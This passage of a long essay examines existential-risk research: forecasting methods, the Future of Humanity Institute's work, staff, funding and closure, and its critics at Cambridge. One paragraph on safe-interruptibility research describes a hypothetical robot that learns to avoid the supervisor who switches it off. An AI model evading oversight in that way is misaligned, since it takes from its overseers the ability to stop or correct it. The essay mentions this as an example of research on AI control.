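She is more persuasive about what to do. She wants central control of the most advanced systems, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For an accumulative one, she wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the banking system. A government could do both. If it had money for only one, it would have to decide which kind of catastrophe was more likely, and it couldn't do that from the distinction alone.

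### What evidence would help

Smaller disasters give some support to the systems approach. The earthquake that struck Chile in February 2010 released about 500 times as much energy as the one in Haiti six weeks earlier. Yet it killed about 500 people, while the Haiti earthquake probably killed well over 100,000. A forecaster who knew only the size of the two earthquakes would have expected more deaths in Chile. Information about the buildings and the crowding in Port-au-Prince might have corrected that forecast.

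But vulnerability can be measured badly. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for readiness for epidemics, and both then had a great many deaths from COVID-19. In some later studies, which adjusted for age and unreported deaths, the index performed better. Still, a government that trusted the ranking in 2019 would have misjudged how safe it was.

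A fair test would use a few hundred past shocks, such as droughts, epidemics and bank failures, whose results are known to the organisers but not to the modellers. One group of modellers would predict the damage from the size of each shock alone. A second group would also use information about the society it struck and any other crises that society faced at the time. If the second group did much better, especially on the largest disasters, we would have more reason to trust combined models of existential risk. If the extra information helped only with smaller disasters, Ord's simpler method would look better. No such test could include an extinction, so we would have to extrapolate from either result.

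Deogin might reject the test, because he thinks society is too complex to forecast and that we should explore what *could* happen instead. This objection would be a reason to distrust Ord's numbers, but it would also leave no way to show that the systems approach does better.

A more accurate model might also leave funding unchanged. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics are about twice as important as great-power war, contributing 3.3 percentage points of risk against 1.7. If we keep his view that war accounts for a tenth of total risk but use the superforecasters' figures instead, war is ten times as important as engineered pandemics, contributing 0.1 points against 0.01. A donor choosing between peace research and vaccines therefore needs an estimate for each hazard as well as an understanding of how disputes between countries affect other dangers. Cremer and Kemp accept that researchers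 should go on studying hazards.

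## How narrow the work was in practice

Critics of the Oxford school mostly quote three philosophers, but most of the staff at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in its later years came from disciplines other than philosophy, and many never wrote about the value of the far future. We can check the charge of narrowness against records of what the staff worked on, who funded them and who cited the results.

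### What the institute worked on

Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) gives the fullest account of the research, though he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They did their early work on human enhancement partly because it brought in European Union funding. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*, and AI became the institute's main subject.

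In 2011 and 2012 the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety, the study of how to build systems that people can control. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, for example, looked for ways to train a robot so that being switched off wouldn't affect what it learned. Suppose a robot earns points for every box it moves, and a supervisor sometimes has to stop it. The robot may learn that it earns less when she is nearby, and start to avoid her. This research is computer science, and an engineer could use it without having any opinion about posthumans.

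Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to study how governments and companies should handle AI, and his group became the institute's largest. Jeffrey Ding wrote a report on China's AI capabilities that corrected several common misconceptions. Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits with the rest of humanity.

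The Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity team took part in United Nations talks on biological weapons. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at the institute ran a forecasting website with 10,000 users a day, and Jan Brauner and colleagues estimated how well different government measures had slowed the disease. The institute's *Archived Papers* lists among its reports a proposal for a British institute of biological security and a 2022 paper on improving forecasts of existential risk. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the forecasting paper, later led the study of the tournament in which superforecasters and specialists disagreed about extinction.

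Between 2013 and 2016 the institute even studied systemic risk, with funding from the reinsurer Amlin. Reinsurers insure other insurers, and most of them estimate the damage from hurricanes and earthquakes with the same few models. If ten companies all used one model that was badly wrong one time in ten, they would all be wrong together that often, and a single storm might then ruin the whole industry. With independent models of the same quality, all ten would hardly ever be wrong at once. The team devised a scoring system for this danger.

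Liu, Avin and their colleagues later applied much the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. But Sandberg says the project was "not a natural fit", and the institute handed it on to another group in Oxford. Bostrom's researchers clearly knew how to study connected failures but put most of their effort elsewhere, which gives some support to the critics of their method.

### Who worked there

The staff differed more in their training than in how the earliest of them were recruited. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom wanted "brainpower especially", and people willing to work on subjects with no settled method. One of his earliest recruits, Sandberg, was a fellow Swede and fellow member of the Extropians, an online transhumanist community.

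Later recruits came from a wider range of disciplines. From 2018 the institute funded doctoral students in law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects, and shortly before the pandemic it had about 40 staff. Sandberg thinks it could have been more diverse still, and blames the university's rules. He says they made it nearly impossible to give a senior post to someone whose discipline belonged outside the philosophy faculty, favoured candidates from elite universities, and sometimes prevented the institute from hiring people from under-represented groups.

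The institute also filtered its staff by giving them contracts of two or three years and offering an extension to only about 30 per cent. Sandberg thinks this selected people who loved the work rather than careerists. It might also have selected people who agreed with their colleagues, but his account contains no evidence either way. He gives no figures for the sex, nationality or discipline of the staff, so we can't test the charge about people from his account alone.

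### The overlap with Cambridge

The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype. Sandberg calls the two places "sibling institutes". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the administrator at Oxford when he helped to set up the Cambridge centre, and he became its first executive director. (Sandberg says he was the only person known to be able to work on the bus between the two cities.)

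Researchers from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes continued to work together. In 2019 Shahar Avin came from Cambridge to lead the design of a game about possible futures with AI, and in 2021 researchers from both universities wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. *Democratising Risk* itself had one author at each institute. In 2025 Sandberg co-wrote a paper on systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk with Beard, Kemp, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

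The people who disagree over method belong to a single network and have often worked together. The Cambridge centre also shares some of the features its members criticise. It belongs to a university as old and rich as Oxford, and Cremer and Kemp themselves point out that a technology millionaire co-founded it and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board.

### Who paid

Sandberg gives these figures for the institute's main sources of money:

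| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| The same school, for work on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
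| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy is a foundation set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its two grants came to £14.9 million, more than three times the total of the first four rows. The institute left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent because the philosophy faculty limited its hiring, so the size of a grant is better evidence of what the funder wanted than of what the researchers did.

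Cremer and Kemp looked at the whole field, adding up the grants in Open Philanthropy's database on 1 December 2021. They found over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $196 million for risks from AI, though not all the AI grants concerned existential risk. If no grant appears under two headings, AI received 59 per cent of this money. They also say that Bostrom's institute had received over $14 million from the foundation. The £14.9 million in Sandberg's figures was worth nearer $19 million at the exchange rates of the time, so their figure looks too low.

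These sums show that a few very rich people paid for much of the work, but not that anyone changed a conclusion to please a donor. James Martin already thought this century was "make or break" before he gave Bostrom any money, so the two men agreed from the start. But a donor can narrow a field without influencing anyone's opinions, by paying for the people he agrees with.

Sandberg says that in the early years the researchers had to take on less relevant projects because academic funders would pay for them, and that Open Philanthropy's money finally let them choose their own. He also describes the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission". It gave the researchers this freedom partly because they already shared its aims, and it might not have offered the same to a critic of those aims.

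### Counting citations

In the citation counts that Cremer and Kemp compared in May 2021, Bostrom's two papers had 1,046 citations and the paper by Liu and colleagues had 24, a ratio of about 44 to 1. But Bostrom's papers had been in print for about 19 and 8 years, and the other for about three. Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations each per year in print, and the paper by Liu and colleagues averaged 8, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

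Even this adjustment is rough. Papers often take a few years to become known, which puts the newer one at a disadvantage. But hardly anyone worked on existential risk in the early 2000s, so Bostrom's first paper had few potential readers for much of the time since it was published.

Citation counts are good evidence that people in the field felt they had to mention Bostrom, but weaker evidence that they agreed with him, since *Democratising Risk* cites the papers it criticises. A single paper also can't represent every alternative to his approach.

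### A map of the literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used a much wider sample in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications, for documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437.

They then grouped documents that cited the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents cited it too, because two papers that both cite an obscure study of seaweed farming are more likely to be about the same subject than two that both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper. After a program had sorted them into clusters, the researchers removed irrelevant documents, such as those that used "existential risk" to describe an illness. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

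The number of documents grew from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. In the first decade, most of them were about the field's basic ideas or about governance. Later research expanded into climate change, pandemics and how to feed people after a catastrophe. AI now accounts for about a quarter of the documents each year, and climate change for slightly less. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and ecosystem collapse gets surprisingly little attention. The subject matter is therefore much broader than in 2002, though still uneven.

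Bostrom and Ord wrote several of the most prominent works, but Seth Baum and David Denkenberger are the most prolific authors. Baum helped to connect planetary boundaries with catastrophic risk and is the dominant author in the cluster on the field's foundations. Denkenberger works on emergency food.

The evidence about who did the work supports the critics more clearly. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed about 60 per cent of the publications. About 75 per cent of the authors were men, including the ten most prolific. The share of men was highest, at about 85 per cent, in the cluster on resilience and food security. Its authors look for remedies that would help after several different disasters, as systems researchers recommend, so a broader method has not brought a more varied group of people. Only the clusters on pandemics and biotechnology had close to equal numbers of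 men and women.

These findings call for some caution. Jehn and colleagues used software to guess authors' sex from their first names, and they didn't compare the result directly with neighbouring fields such as philosophy or computer science. Searching for two phrases also misses most research on nuclear war, which is older than either phrase, and much of the technical work on AI safety, which appears on internet forums. Since Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", a search for it was likely to find many people who had read him.

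About half the documents, including *Democratising Risk* and Schuster and Woods's book, had no connection to the main group. The catalogue's lists of references are sometimes wrong or missing, which may partly explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that the field ignored its critics. The reviewers also have an interest in the subject, since Kemp is one of them and others work at organisations they discuss.

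### How effective altruists received *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Cremer announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum and described how difficult it had been to publish. In the post, she and Kemp say they went through 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. Many reviewers were helpful, but others accused them of bad intentions, and Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

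Some reviewers told them that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist or wasn't dominant, and that effective altruists welcomed criticism. According to the post, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars said in private that critics of the movement's central figures might lose the chance of a grant. The writers name none of these scholars, describe no threat from a funder, and say they don't know whether the fears were justified.

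The first replies were friendly. MacAskill wrote that he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, but was sorry about what had happened. He offered to help find money for anyone who wanted to write detailed criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. Other grantmakers replied that such criticism would not count against an applicant, and one added that whoever had said otherwise didn't speak for Open Philanthropy.

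Others disliked the paper itself. One reader called it "poorly argued" and complained that it covered too much, often gave citations where it needed arguments, and never discussed how a democratic process could include future generations. The same reader asked whether the danger to the authors' funding was real, but also thought funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful ideas. Several people objected strongly to that, but the exchange would still not have reassured anyone already worried about losing a grant.

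Both accounts of the funders can be true, since a foundation's staff may welcome criticism while researchers who have never met them assume the opposite. When a few donors pay for most of a field, a junior researcher would be taking a serious risk by criticising them to find out. The record of grants is better evidence than assurances. Open Philanthropy funded the review by Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, which repeats some of the complaints in *Democratising Risk*. But that is only one case, and Kemp was well known by then.

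### Why the institute closed

Sandberg blames the institute's closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The institute once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant paid into its account, after the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring. Dafoe's group left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions. Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

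Sandberg also admits that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics, sent messages that people elsewhere in the university misunderstood, and kept working informally after the institute had grown too large for it. The university said in a brief statement that it regularly reviewed how it organised research, that the decision had been difficult, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. The faculty has not answered Sandberg in comparable detail.

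Some critics connected the closure with Bostrom's reputation. In 1996, when he was in his early twenties, he had written to the Extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He published the email in January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives. He apologised, called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, saying it wasn't his field. Many readers found the apology inadequate. The university condemned the views in the email and investigated. According to a letter Bostrom later published, it concluded in August 2023 that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

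The email can't have caused the 2020 freeze, which began more than two years before the email became a public scandal. The decision about contracts came after the scandal, and the faculty may have been less willing to rescue an institute whose director had embarrassed the university. That is a reasonable guess, but neither the university, in its statement, nor Sandberg gives it as a reason.

We can learn something from the email about the circle that Bostrom and one of his first recruits came from, but nothing about whether Dafoe's group was right about AI companies or Brauner's group was right about COVID-19.

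### Where the work went

Dafoe's group became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation. The Global Priorities Institute closed in July 2025, leaving the university without either of the institutes where the Oxford school had done most of its work. MacAskill had already moved to Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI. Ord stayed at the university as a senior researcher at its AI Governance Initiative. Bostrom left Oxford after his institute closed and became principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit. "Macrostrategy" is his word for the study of how present actions affect humanity in the long term.

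The Cambridge centre outlasted both. In May 2025 two of its senior researchers, Sundaram and Mani, completed a review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, in which they thank people at the United Nations disaster office and the International Science Council for their help. So the critics still have their own university centre and the Oxford school does not, though Ord still works at Oxford.

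Outside the university, MacAskill and Bostrom are free of the philosophy faculty's rules, but their organisations depend more heavily on donors. The move also lets us test Sandberg's explanation for the old institute's lack of diversity. If the faculty's rules were the main obstacle, the new organisations should be able to hire a noticeably wider range of people. If their staff turn out much the same, the cause was probably the network they recruit from.
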